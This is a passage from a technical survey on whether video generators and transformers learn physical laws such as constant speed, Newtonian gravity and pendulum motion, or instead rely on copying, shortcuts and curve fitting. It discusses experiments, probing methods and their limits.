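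The same test was repeated with the other pairs of attributes. A model trained on small red balls and large blue ones kept the ball's colour and changed its size in all 202 test clips. A model trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones made a slow blue ball speed up. When shape conflicted with size or speed, the model changed the shape. Overall, colour was preserved most strongly, followed by size, speed and shape.

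The order of preference among attributes is clear when each attribute takes only two extreme values, such as speeds of exactly 1.0 and 4.0, but weaker when the values vary continuously. With continuous values, the model kept both size and speed correct in most new combinations, with a slight preference for size at the extremes. It also combined colour and size well most of the time. Only conflicts between colour and speed still produced large errors. A control model trained only on red balls did not make these errors, so they come from the conflict between the attributes. The pattern held when the researchers repeated several of the tests with a different compression network, taken from the CogVideo generator.

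They suggest that the order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Turning a blue ball red changes every pixel of the ball, while turning a ball into a square changes only the corners. To test this, they replaced the square with a ring, because turning a ring into a ball means filling in the hole, which changes many more pixels. The model then no longer kept the colour reliably. It sometimes turned a red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring.

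Given that result, the ranking probably depends on these particular shapes and sizes and isn't a general fact about how video models represent objects. The ranking still points to a more general problem with training on pixels. The loss gives most weight to whatever covers the most area, and a ball's speed affects relatively few pixels from one frame to the next, even though the rest of the motion depends on it.

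The contests resemble the earlier example in which mass always follows size. In the training clips, "blue" predicted "fast" perfectly, so a model could learn that rule without storing any clips. *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (2026) interprets the results this way, as shortcut learning. Unlike the hidden mass of a ball, however, the speed was visible in the opening frames, so the model had the information it needed but gave more weight to colour.

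### New combinations of familiar objects

Scaling did help in the test of new combinations. The scenes came from PHYRE, a simulator of two-dimensional puzzles in which objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four varying objects, which included grey balls, bars, a jar and a standing stick. Kang and colleagues kept 10 of the 70 combinations, or templates, for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips per template. They chose the set of 6 so that every pair of object types met at least once.

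Because everything starts at rest, the model received only the first frame. Objects with irregular shapes and similar colours made velocities hard to measure, so ten people watched the generated clips and judged, on first impression, whether the physics looked right. The share that looked wrong was:

| Model | Training templates | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
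| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues therefore recommend adding more kinds of combination rather than just more clips. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the number of clips rose from 600,000 to 6 million along with the number of templates. But the model trained on 6 templates already did well on familiar templates, so a shortage of clips was probably not its main problem.

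Raters' approval also doesn't show that a prediction is correct, since some generated clips looked plausible but differed from the simulator's result. Kang and colleagues attribute some of these differences to ambiguity in the frames. A difference of less than a pixel can determine whether a ball fits through a gap or which side of a block it falls off. In such scenes, no model that sees only the frames could be sure of the outcome. This ambiguity can't explain the failures at constant speed, where the frames show the velocity almost exactly.

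Two smaller experiments tested whether models could combine motions learned from separate clips. In one, half the training clips showed a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, and the other half showed the red ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. When both moved at once, the model predicted both motions correctly. In the other, the model learned collisions and wall bounces from separate clips and then correctly predicted a collision followed by a bounce. When the bounce clips contained no red ball, however, the ball sometimes disappeared after the collision, as if the model had switched to imitating those clips. Many of the failures in the larger PHYRE experiment were similar, with objects vanishing or changing shape.

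### Does this show copying?

Copying whole clips can't explain these successes, because no training clip showed the ball and the square moving together. Kang and colleagues describe the model as retrieving segments of clips and combining them. This fits the evidence better but is harder to test, since one can describe almost any correct prediction as a combination of suitable segments.

They judged the models by their output alone, and at least three other explanations would produce much of the same output.

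- **Levelling off.** If layer normalisation makes the output flatten out at speed 4, the model gives the same answer as one that copies the fastest training clip.
- **Learned expectations about speed.** A diffusion model learns which clips are likely. If no training ball ever moves at 2.5, the model may treat opening frames that show 2.5 as a poor view of a slow ball or a fast one. That would produce the shifts towards the two bands, and the occasional reversals, without any stored example.
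- **Shortcuts.** A rule such as "blue balls are fast" explains the attribute contests.

The mirrored clips changed the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model was copying, because any of these mechanisms would respond to a change in the data. A generated clip that reproduced incidental details of one particular training clip would be stronger evidence, but clips this simple have few such details.

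A rough calculation also suggests that the models predicted speeds somewhere between the true speed and the nearest training speed. If a third of the test clips changed only the radius and the out-of-range speeds were spread evenly, a model that always predicted the nearest training speed, 1 or 4, would have an average error of about 0.6 to 0.7. The reported errors were lower, mostly between 0.33 and 0.43. The comparison is loose, because fast balls leave the picture after a few frames and the mix of tests may have been different.

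Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested this question on existing large video generators. They asked three open models (LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter) to generate falling, sliding and bouncing objects, mostly from a first frame and a text prompt describing the physics, such as gravity on the Moon. They tracked the object in each clip and calculated the gravity, friction or bounciness that its motion implied. If the models copy the nearest familiar case, the measured value should follow the requested value up to a limit and then stop changing. If they fall back on a single default, such as Earth's gravity, the measured value should drift towards that default.

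Neither pattern fitted any of the eight model-and-task pairs that had enough usable data. In several of them, the value the model produced depended on the random seed, the number that sets the starting noise for generation. CogVideoX produced gravity of about 11.4 with one seed, whether the requested value was 5 or 15, and about 7.1 with another.

This rules out simple clamping for those models, but perhaps not copying in a broader sense. If the seed influences which familiar motion a model imitates, each seed would produce its own fixed value, which is what Khanbayov and Kurban saw. The test also differs from the one in Box2D, where the opening frames showed the speed, because a prompt about Jupiter leaves the model to work out how a drawn disc should move there. The evidence also has large gaps. For ten of the eighteen pairs, no clip contained motion that the tracker could fit, and the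 seed clearly determined the result in only five of the other eight. All three generators are older models.

### What follows from small models and plain shapes

Kang and colleagues trained their model from scratch on video from their own simulator, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. A generator trained on internet video may have been trained on clips much like the test, in which case a correct answer would be weak evidence that it had learned the law.

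The results apply most directly to models that have seen only plain discs and squares on a plain background. Red things move at many different speeds in ordinary video, so a model trained on it has plenty of evidence that colour doesn't determine speed, while a model trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones has none. The colour contests therefore probably exaggerate how much large generators would confuse colour with speed.

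To check whether pretraining helps, Kang and colleagues trained Stable Video Diffusion, an open generator, for another 300,000 steps on constant-speed clips. Its error was 0.0505 on speeds within the training range and 0.9081 outside it, compared with 0.0138 and 0.3583 for their own 89.5-million-parameter model. Pretraining didn't solve the problem here, but this is a weak test of what it can do, because the pretrained model's error was almost four times as high even on familiar speeds. Kang and colleagues attribute its poor results to the difference between internet videos and simple moving discs.

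Later results with larger generators are mixed. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) found that objects fall too slowly in generated videos, and that the 14-billion-parameter versions of Wan and Cosmos made them fall more slowly than smaller versions did. This fits the finding that scale alone doesn't help. But a small add-on network trained on 100 clips of a single falling ball partly corrected the error, and the improvement carried over to two-ball drops and inclined planes. Copying the nearest of the 100 clips could hardly produce motion down a slope, although the original training videos may well have included such motion. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* also found that adapted pretrained models can follow a nonlinear law on unseen cases.

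### Repeating the experiment

*Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the test with the same simulator and added a ball that bounces and a ball that grows or shrinks as it moves. Its diffusion baseline, a transformer like those of Kang and colleagues, failed in the same way. For motion at constant speed, the baseline's average error in position rose from 0.081 within the training range to 0.705 outside it.

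However, the size of the failure varied considerably with the set-up. Across two resolutions and two training schemes (one motion at a time, or all five together), the out-of-range error for constant speed ranged from 0.172 to 0.705. It was higher at the higher resolution, whereas Kang and colleagues found that resolution made little difference. The failure seems robust, but we shouldn't rely much on its exact size in any one experiment.

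Li and colleagues then tested a model with some of the physics of motion built in. It reduces each frame to a set of coordinates and works out their velocity and acceleration from the three opening frames. A small network predicts only how the acceleration changes, and fixed arithmetic does the rest:

new acceleration = old acceleration + predicted change

new velocity = old velocity + new acceleration

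new position = old position + new velocity

with the time between frames set to 1. For constant speed, the out-of-range error was 0.046, against 0.044 in range. The model has about 4 million parameters, and the baseline has 106 million.

If the network outputs zero, these equations continue any motion with constant acceleration, at any speed, so the model has little left to learn about a ball that rolls steadily or falls. The collision is a fairer test because the network has to produce a sudden change. The error after impact rose from 0.063 inside the training range to 0.104 outside it, while the baseline's error rose from 0.070 to 0.333. When the equations were removed and the network predicted the change in position directly, the constant-speed error outside the range went back up to 0.297.

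These comparisons come from a single run of each model, on simple shapes. They support one part of the argument about copying, which is that the clips contain the information needed for a correct prediction and a model that carries velocity forward can use it. They don't show that a model would learn to do this from pixels without help. *Render, Don't Decode* (2026) also reports that its model, NOVA, handled collisions with radii and speeds outside the training range, but the evidence is four example sequences, without error figures.

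### Which physics transfers when the model sees the actions

In robotics, a video model usually also receives the robot's planned movements and predicts what they will cause. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this with eight simulated tasks, covering rigid objects, deformable objects, particles and jointed arms. For each task, they trained a separate diffusion transformer of about 200 million parameters on 1,000 to 2,000 recordings. Each model received the first frame and all the actions, and generated the rest of the video.

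Each task has its own out-of-range test. The table gives the squared error, in thousandths, weighted towards the parts of the picture that move.

| Task | What changed in the test | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push Cube | Position and number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Reacher (two-link arm) | Goals in unseen corners | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Stack Cube | Direction of the stacking target | 10.9 | 13.4 |
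| Pour Water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Push Sand | More sand | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Push Rope | A longer rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Cloth Move | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Robot Arm | A wider range of arm positions | 13.5 | 53.8 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that complexity affects transfer more than the type of physics does. Pushing cubes and moving a two-link arm transfer well, because a few numbers describe the whole motion. The seven-jointed robot arm and the cloth transfer worst. Even where the general motion is right, cubes sometimes vanish, a sand pile shrinks, and part of the water disappears, much as objects go missing in PHYRE.

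The ranking depends, though, on whether the increase in error is measured in absolute or proportional terms. The rope's error rose almost fivefold, a larger proportional increase than the robot arm's, but it started so low that the absolute increase looks modest. The cubes' error decreased outside the training range, so those test clips must have been easier in some respect. Pixel error depends partly on how much of the picture moves, so it measures the physics less directly than a ball's velocity does.

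The push-cube result is also consistent with the failures at constant speed. The actions in that task give the pusher's target position at every step, so the model doesn't have to maintain a speed by itself. It mostly has to learn that a cube moves when something pushes it.

Scaling looks more useful here than in the Box2D experiments. When Xue and colleagues went from about 200 million to about 800 million parameters, the robot arm's out-of-range error fell by 32 per cent and its in-range error by 19 per cent. For the cloth, the reductions were 16 and 7 per cent. They take this as a sign that larger models learn more of the physical structure. Part of the gain may simply be general improvement that helps both inside and outside the training range. These models had far fewer recordings and still made substantial errors on familiar scenes. In the Box2D experiments, the in-range error was almost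 at the floor, so a bigger model had little left to improve. Even the largest model's error on the robot arm was nearly four times as high outside the training range as inside it.

Giving the model more detailed actions had a much larger effect with cloth. When the two grippers holding the cloth could move independently, and the model received both sets of movements, the plain pixel error fell from 23.8 to 6.9 outside the range but rose from 10.7 to 12.9 within it. Part of the drop may come from easier test clips, since the error was then lower outside the range than within it. With cubes, adding a second pusher raised the error from 2.9 to 6.0 within the range and from 3.0 to 10.0 outside it.

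## Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A video model has to find the moving objects in a picture before it can predict where they will go. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, removed that difficulty by giving a transformer the positions of planets as numbers. The governing law was Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

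F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer predicted new orbits almost perfectly. After further training on a small sample of the forces acting on planets, it got the remaining forces badly wrong.

### Ten million solar systems

Each training sequence described one simulated solar system with a sun and up to ten planets. Vafa and colleagues drew the masses and orbits at random, using orbit shapes typical of known exoplanets, and left out the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the sun's. A sequence listed the x and y coordinates of every body at intervals of a week or six months, for 1,000 observations in all.

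The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned to predict the next position in 10 million such sequences. Vafa and colleagues divided the coordinate range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth–Sun distance) into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide. The model predicted a coordinate by choosing a bin, much as a language model chooses a word.

On solar systems outside the training set, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). A hundred steps into a rollout, their squared error was about a thousandth of that from repeating the last known position.

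Predicting orbits this accurately doesn't require any notion of force. Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and astronomers could predict orbits from his rules before Newton explained why planets follow them. In the simulated solar systems, where planets don't affect each other, Kepler's rules and Newton's law give exactly the same paths.

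### The inductive bias probe

To find out which kind of rule the transformer had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave it new tasks with very few examples and looked at how it filled in the rest. They call the method an *inductive bias probe*. Under Newtonian mechanics, the relative position, relative velocity and masses of the two bodies fix everything that happens next. If the network organises orbits by this state, its guesses on a new task should depend on the state and on nothing else. The probe has six steps:

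1. Invent a task by choosing a random weighted sum of the state variables, and compute its value at 100 points taken from different sequences.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on those 100 examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Repeat this with 100 invented tasks, to get 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run all the copies on the same unseen inputs and measure, for each pair of inputs, how far apart the outputs are on average.
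5. Do the same with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state instead of a list of positions.
6. Sort the pairs by how far apart the oracle places them, and check whether the transformer places them equally far apart.

If two planets in different solar systems have the same position and velocity relative to equally heavy suns, the oracle gives them nearly the same output on every invented task. A transformer that relied on the state would do the same, but the actual transformer often gave different outputs for nearly identical states and similar outputs for very different ones.

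One objection is that the oracle is given the planet's own mass, which the transformer can't infer from an orbit around a much heavier sun, since a pebble would follow the same path. Vafa and colleagues addressed most of this objection in a second experiment. They trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both moved noticeably, and gave it two labelled points from every orbit it had to complete, which should reveal any constant such as a mass. The transformer still matched the oracle poorly.

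### Training the network to predict forces

The force test used the eight planets of our solar system. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the true force at 1 per cent of the points in each orbit, after scaling the forces so that the planets' masses no longer mattered. Many of the predicted forces neither pointed at the sun nor grew stronger as the planet came closer to it, as the true forces do. An oracle that averaged the forces of the two most similar labelled states did well, so the labels contained enough information to predict the forces.

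In a larger test, the network predicted the size of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, again with two labelled points from each test orbit. The researchers then applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. They did this for five samples and got five formulas, none of them Newton's. Two of these were F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)), neither of which contains the distance. The search recovered the correct law all five times from the oracle's predictions.

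The network failed to use Newton's law, but that failure doesn't show that it held several laws at once. Vafa and colleagues describe it as behaving as if it built a different law for each sample. However, the five samples were random draws from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so it computed a single function throughout. Probably no short formula describes that function, and the search returned formulas that fit the peculiarities of each sample.

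A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks keep what they need to predict the next step and lose much of the rest. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, yet it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

### Bins that have no neighbours

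*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines why the orbit model failed, starting with the bins. The transformer represents each bin by a vector of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but their initial vectors are unrelated, so the network has to learn from the data that they are neighbours.

Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for the direction along which the bin vectors best matched the true coordinates. The best match had an R² of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, roughly twice the distance from the Sun to Jupiter. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that represents positions this inaccurately would have difficulty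 computing it.

More data helps, but slowly. In experiments with small networks and sine waves, the shortfall from a perfect map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the gains slowed markedly as the data grew towards 100 million tokens, while cutting the number to 128 improved the map dramatically. Too few bins make the predictions coarse, however, so the best number lies in between.

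The poor map may have contributed to the failure, but Liu and colleagues didn't show that it was the cause. They examined only the vectors that enter the network and acknowledge that later layers could hold the map in a nonlinear form. The network's very accurate predictions suggest that it could use some information about which bins were close together.

An alternative is to give the network continuous coordinates, so that the inputs already encode distance. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues tuned both versions, adding noise to the past inputs during training for the continuous one, and found that the continuous version then had the smaller error over 50-step rollouts at every training set size. But it still didn't learn Newton's law when it could use a long history.

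### Two past positions or a hundred

Newton's law is a *second-order* law: it fixes a planet's acceleration, which is the rate of change of its velocity. To predict the next position, one needs the current position and velocity, and two successive positions supply both. Write q(t) for the planet's position relative to the sun and δ for the time between records. The velocity over the last step was (q(t) − q(t−1))/δ. Gravity changes it by δ times the acceleration a(t), and the planet then moves for another step at the new velocity:

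q(t+1) ≈ 2q(t) − q(t−1) + δ²a(t), with a(t) = −GM q(t)/|q(t)|³

where M is the mass of the sun. No earlier position appears in the formula.

Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and δ = 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987), and it is now at (1, 0). The formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as its next position, and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

Kepler's route uses the history instead. Every orbit around a sun at the origin satisfies

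|q| = p − e₁x − e₂y

where x and y are the planet's coordinates, p sets the size of the orbit, and e₁ and e₂ set how elongated it is and which way it points. Three past positions are enough to solve for the three unknowns. The planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which fixes how far along the ellipse it will be at the next record. A network can therefore continue the curve without ever computing a force, provided it sees enough past positions.

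Liu and colleagues varied the context length of transformers trained on orbits around a single fixed sun with GM = 1. They then used *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, fitted after training to estimate a chosen quantity without changing the network. The force probes estimated the size of the force and its two components, and the ellipse probes estimated the lengths of the axes and a vector that gives the orbit's orientation and elongation.

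| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The balance shifted steadily as the context grew. *Drawing Auxiliary Lines* (Yang, 2026) also found that, at a context length of 100, ellipse quantities were easier to read from the transformer's activations than force. Vafa and colleagues note that graph networks can recover the law of gravity when Newton's laws of motion are built into their design. Yang added a graph network's output to the transformer's input, which moved the activations towards force, but the ellipse quantities remained easier to read.

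The ellipse fitter also predicted better, as networks with longer contexts had lower errors over the rollout. Longer contexts probably help by reducing the effect of noise. If each position is off by 0.01 and the records are 0.2 apart in time, the velocity computed from two of them is typically off by about 0.07, and the resulting error grows along the orbit. A fit to a hundred positions averages out most of the noise. The training objective therefore favors the solution that Liu and colleagues regard as less fundamental, and does little to steer a network that can use the whole history toward the other.

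A context length of 2 suffices here only because every orbit has the same sun. If the sun were twice as heavy, a planet that passed through the same two positions as the one in the example would next move to about (0.940, 0.199). The sun's mass varied tenfold in the data of Vafa and colleagues, so a network would need at least three positions to infer how strongly the sun pulls.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu argues that the ellipse fitter is a legitimate model of the world, since people catch balls by continuing the curve, without solving Newton's equations. Several internal models can do equally well when the only task is to predict planetary motion, so Liu suggests training on more varied motion or making some of the transformer's attention local. Liu advises against a strict limit on context, because a video generator needs a long memory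 to keep its scenes consistent.

### Does the force-based network extrapolate better?

Liu and colleagues "speculate" that a network that has found the mechanism will cope with situations far from its training data, while one that only fits a curve will not. They didn't test this, since their training and test orbits all came from the same ranges.

The conjecture is less obvious than it sounds, because Kepler's geometry holds for ellipses of any size. A network that had learned it would also predict larger orbits correctly. Kepler's geometry and Newton's law give different predictions only when paths stop being ellipses, for example when another planet is heavy enough to pull the first one off course.

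The force-based network was trained on orbits at distances between 0.1 and 3.6 from the sun, and an R² of 0.999 within that range doesn't show that the learned force is right farther out. If the network extended the force curve in a straight line from 3.6, as ReLU networks tend to, the predicted force would fall to zero at a distance of 5.4 and push the planet away beyond that.

The most encouraging later result comes from a simpler system. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) trained transformers on the logistic map, the rule

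x(t+1) = r x(t)(1 − x(t))

in which x lies between 0 and 1 and r is a fixed setting. For r between 2 and 3, the training range, x settles on a single value. Above 3 it alternates between two values, then four, then eight, and eventually becomes chaotic. A network with 8,304 parameters, given r and one past value of x, reproduced these doublings up to a cycle of 128 values. The spacing of the doublings shrank by a ratio of 4.6687, where the theoretical limit is 4.6692.

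So a network can learn a one-step rule from calm behaviour and extrapolate it to behaviour absent from its training data. Several features of this example make extrapolation easier, though. The network receives the exact state and the setting r, so it doesn't have to infer either. Its layers multiply quantities together, which suits a rule made of products, and it has no layer normalisation to limit the size of its output. The result therefore doesn't show that a short context was responsible for the extrapolation.

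Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, studied orbits, but they used a context of 999 positions, so their study isn't a direct test either. They fine-tuned transformers on 25 force labels per orbit, then applied them to altered orbits without further training. Their score is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, averaged over the points, so a network whose predicted force always pointed at the sun would score 1.

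| Orbits | Ordinary transformer | Relative positions and extra training signal |
|---|---|---|
| As in fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.544 |
| More elongated (eccentricity 0.45) | 0.308 | 0.508 |
| Sun's mass doubled | 0.271 | 0.413 |

The second network predicts each planet's movement relative to its sun, and an extra training signal links its representations of the same planet at successive times. It scored better than the first network throughout, although the results come from a single pretraining run. The scores fall only moderately from one row to the next, and both networks were already far from correct on the orbits used for fine-tuning. The main difficulty was learning the force at all, even with the sun's position in the input.

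None of these experiments settles Liu and colleagues' conjecture. Settling it would require training two networks, one with a short context and one with a long context, on the same orbits and then testing both on paths that are not ellipses.

### What a linear probe can show

The evidence that the short-context network is "Newtonian" comes entirely from linear probes. A probe can show that a quantity is decodable from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) describes two standard precautions. A *control task* trains the same probe on meaningless labels to measure how much it can memorise by itself. A *removal test* deletes the information from the activations and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues did not run a removal test.

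With a context length of 2, there is a particular reason for caution. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives

a(t) ≈ (q(t+1) − 2q(t) + q(t−1)) / δ²

so the acceleration is a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct output. Any network that carries its two inputs forward and predicts the next position accurately will contain the direction of the force in a form that a linear probe can read, however it arrived at the prediction. The argument doesn't extend to the size of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. Nor does it explain why the long-context network scored lower. But it means that a high R² for the force components is partly a consequence of accurate prediction.

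Other work shows directly that decoding a quantity from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, added noise to the predictions of an exact simulator of a cart balancing a pole. Probes still recovered the state with an R² of 1, but control of the cart got worse as the predictions did. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) adds that a model can rely on a quantity that no linear probe finds, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the model ignores the quantity. According to *The Objective Decides* (2026), whether a dynamics model uses a conserved quantity that a probe can read depends on the model's training objective, and the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses helps predict where the model will fail out of distribution.

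### When a network fails a new task

Vafa and colleagues designed their test to avoid these problems. If several descriptions of the state can be decoded from a network, a probe can't show which one the network relies on, but the network's behaviour on new tasks can. However, fine-tuning changes the network and might destroy what the test is meant to detect.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged what the network had learned about the physics. They repeated the orbit experiment and tested the network on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the pretraining range. A linear probe on the unchanged network predicted forces that correlated with the true ones at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The same probe applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the probe alone does not explain the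 0.91 result. Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers, where speed and distance became harder to read but mass did not.

They blame the narrow fine-tuning data. The sun's mass varied in pretraining but was always 1 in the fine-tuning orbits, so the network could lower its error with shortcuts that worked only for that mass. This may well explain the poor arrows for our own solar system. It doesn't explain the result of the larger force test, in which Vafa and colleagues used thousands of systems with suns of varying mass and still recovered no sensible law. The 0.91 is also slightly inflated, because Internò and colleagues chose the layer to probe by its results on the same 50 test sets. The formula they extracted from the probe contained a 1/r² term plus another term.

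Fine-tuning can damage what a network learned in pretraining, but it can also make the network seem to have learned more than it did. In a supernova simulation, the pretrained networks predicted badly, and linear probes on them reached correlations of only about 0.2 or less. Full fine-tuning reached 0.71, presumably because the networks learned the task from scratch using the new labels.

A network can fail a new task and still have learned a law. For example, a network that continues ellipses has learned a correct rule about planets but could still fail every question about forces. The results of Vafa and colleagues support a narrower claim that matters more in practice, which is that further training couldn't easily build on whatever the network had learned about gravity. The oracle shows that the labels would have been enough for a learner that started from the state.

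A cleaner test would leave the network unchanged and use its ordinary predictions in a situation where the candidate laws give different results. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give a simple example with two laws, each of which pulls an object towards a centre. The force weakens with the square of the distance under the first law and grows in proportion to distance, as with a spring, under the second. Both give an acceleration of 1 at radius 1. An object circling at radius 1 with speed 1 therefore moves identically under both, and even an endless, noiseless recording wouldn't be enough to distinguish them. If the object were released from rest at radius 2, it would accelerate inwards at 1/4 under the first law and at 2 under the second.

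The simulated solar systems rule out a spring-like force, which would put the sun at the centre of each ellipse instead of at a focus. They can't distinguish Newton's law from Kepler's geometry, because that would require planets heavy enough to disturb each other, and Vafa and colleagues' simulator left out the forces between planets.

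## When the law is learned and the prediction still fails

A model can predict badly even when it has learned the right law. Suppose a model of the ball on the track has learned perfectly that speed stays constant. If it estimates the initial speed as 2.1 metres per second instead of 2, its prediction is a metre off after ten seconds. If it estimates the speed correctly but draws the ball slightly too far forward in each new frame, then re-estimates the speed from those frames, the predicted ball gradually speeds up.

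A wrong prediction can come from the learned law, from the estimate of the current state, or from errors that build up during the rollout. Researchers can't tell which from the size of the trajectory error alone, but they can give the model the true recent motion and measure how much the error falls.

### A lamp in an earthquake

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* applies this idea to a lamp that hangs on a rigid rod from a ceiling while an earthquake shakes the ceiling sideways. The lamp's angle from the vertical, θ, follows the equation

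θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/ℓ) cos θ

where θ′ and θ″ are the angular velocity and acceleration, u″ is the ceiling's acceleration, ℓ is the pendulum's effective length, and ω² = g/ℓ. The sine term is gravity pulling the lamp back, and the right-hand side is the push from the ceiling. The damping ζ is only 0.005, so a swing takes about a minute to die down. Two seconds of shaking therefore say little about how the lamp is moving now, and a model has to carry the state forward.

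The researchers adapted six pretrained image-to-video generators, including Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Cosmos 3 Nano. They froze the original weights and trained small add-on networks on 5,206 simulated videos, using the generators' ordinary loss, which had no term for physics. The videos covered 91 earthquake records, 15 buildings, eight lamp shapes and five lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. Each lasted 12 seconds and began with the lamp at rest.

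A model receives the first frame and the ceiling's movement and generates two seconds of video. It then generates each further two seconds from the last two seconds of its own output. Before the extra training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

The tests of the law have three tiers, each needing a more exact version of the equation than the last. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the lamp behaves as a linear pendulum, which amplifies shaking near its natural frequency and responds little to much faster shaking. All six models reproduced this behaviour, with the strength of the resonance within 6 per cent of the true value.

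The second tier concerns height. A lamp on a rigid rod must rise as it swings outwards, by about x²/2D for a sideways displacement x and a distance D from the pivot. If D is 1 metre, a displacement of 20 centimetres raises the lamp by 2 centimetres, or about one pixel in these videos. Five models kept the lamp close to its arc, while the sixth, SANA-Video 2.0, strayed from it on swings of 10 to 30 degrees.

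The third tier depends on the difference between sin θ and θ. Gravity pulls a lamp back from a large angle less strongly than the linear equation says, so large swings take longer:

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ the largest angle in radians. Between 10 and 60 degrees the period grows by 7.1 per cent. For a length of 1 metre that is an increase from 2.01 to 2.15 seconds, and after 12 seconds a linear pendulum would be about two-fifths of a swing ahead.

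This effect accounts for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, mostly in the 1.0 per cent of two-second windows where the lamp swings beyond 45 degrees. If each video splits into six windows, that 1.0 per cent is roughly 300 windows out of 31,000.

To measure the effect, the researchers stopped the shaking, showed each model two seconds of a true swing that ended with the lamp at its release angle, and timed the motion the model predicted next. Five models lengthened the period at both 45 and 60 degrees with every random seed. SANA did so only at 45 degrees. For those five models, each model's median lengthening was between 60 and 132 per cent of the correct amount.

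A model might have copied the period from those two seconds, so the researchers replaced them with an artificial swing that ended in the same frame but had a period that didn't depend on its size. The share of the lengthening that the models reproduced fell by only 0.02 to 0.20, and the drop faded within six seconds. The models had evidently learned something equivalent to the sine term.

### Releasing the lamp from one frame

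The same models did much worse when given only one frame of the lamp held at a large angle. In all 40 releases from 60 degrees, HunyuanVideo and another model, Helios, left the lamp hanging in mid-air. The others made it swing but mostly got the period wrong. Only Wan reproduced the lengthening of the period, in three of four seeds. From 10 and 20 degrees, each of the six models made the lamp swing in at least 78 of 80 releases.

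HunyuanVideo predicted the lamp's motion correctly from two seconds of history but froze the lamp when given a single frame. The history ended at the end of a swing, when the lamp is momentarily at rest, so both inputs left the lamp in the same physical state. This suggests that the model failed to infer that state from the single frame, rather than that it hadn't learned how gravity moves a displaced lamp. Its training may have encouraged this error, because every training video opened with a motionless lamp hanging straight down, which does stay still until the ceiling moves.

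The models rely heavily on movement in the history. When the researchers gave them two seconds of identical copies of the last frame, the error rose about tenfold.

The models also have to estimate the lamp's length, which sets its period. The researchers gave them the length as a number too, but the models did not use it and estimated the length from the image. When the researchers changed the number for one lamp from a short length to a long one, which would change a pendulum's period by 17 per cent, the period implied by Wan's motion changed by a median of 0.31 per cent.

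In one extension of the study, the model does seem to have failed to learn the law. A block that rocks on the floor should lose some of its angular speed each time it lands. In Wan's generated videos, the loss was 0.31 of the true amount, and it stayed below half even when the model was given the true history. The researchers suggest that impacts are hard to learn because they are brief, whereas the sine term acts on every swing.

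### How far the tests leave the training data

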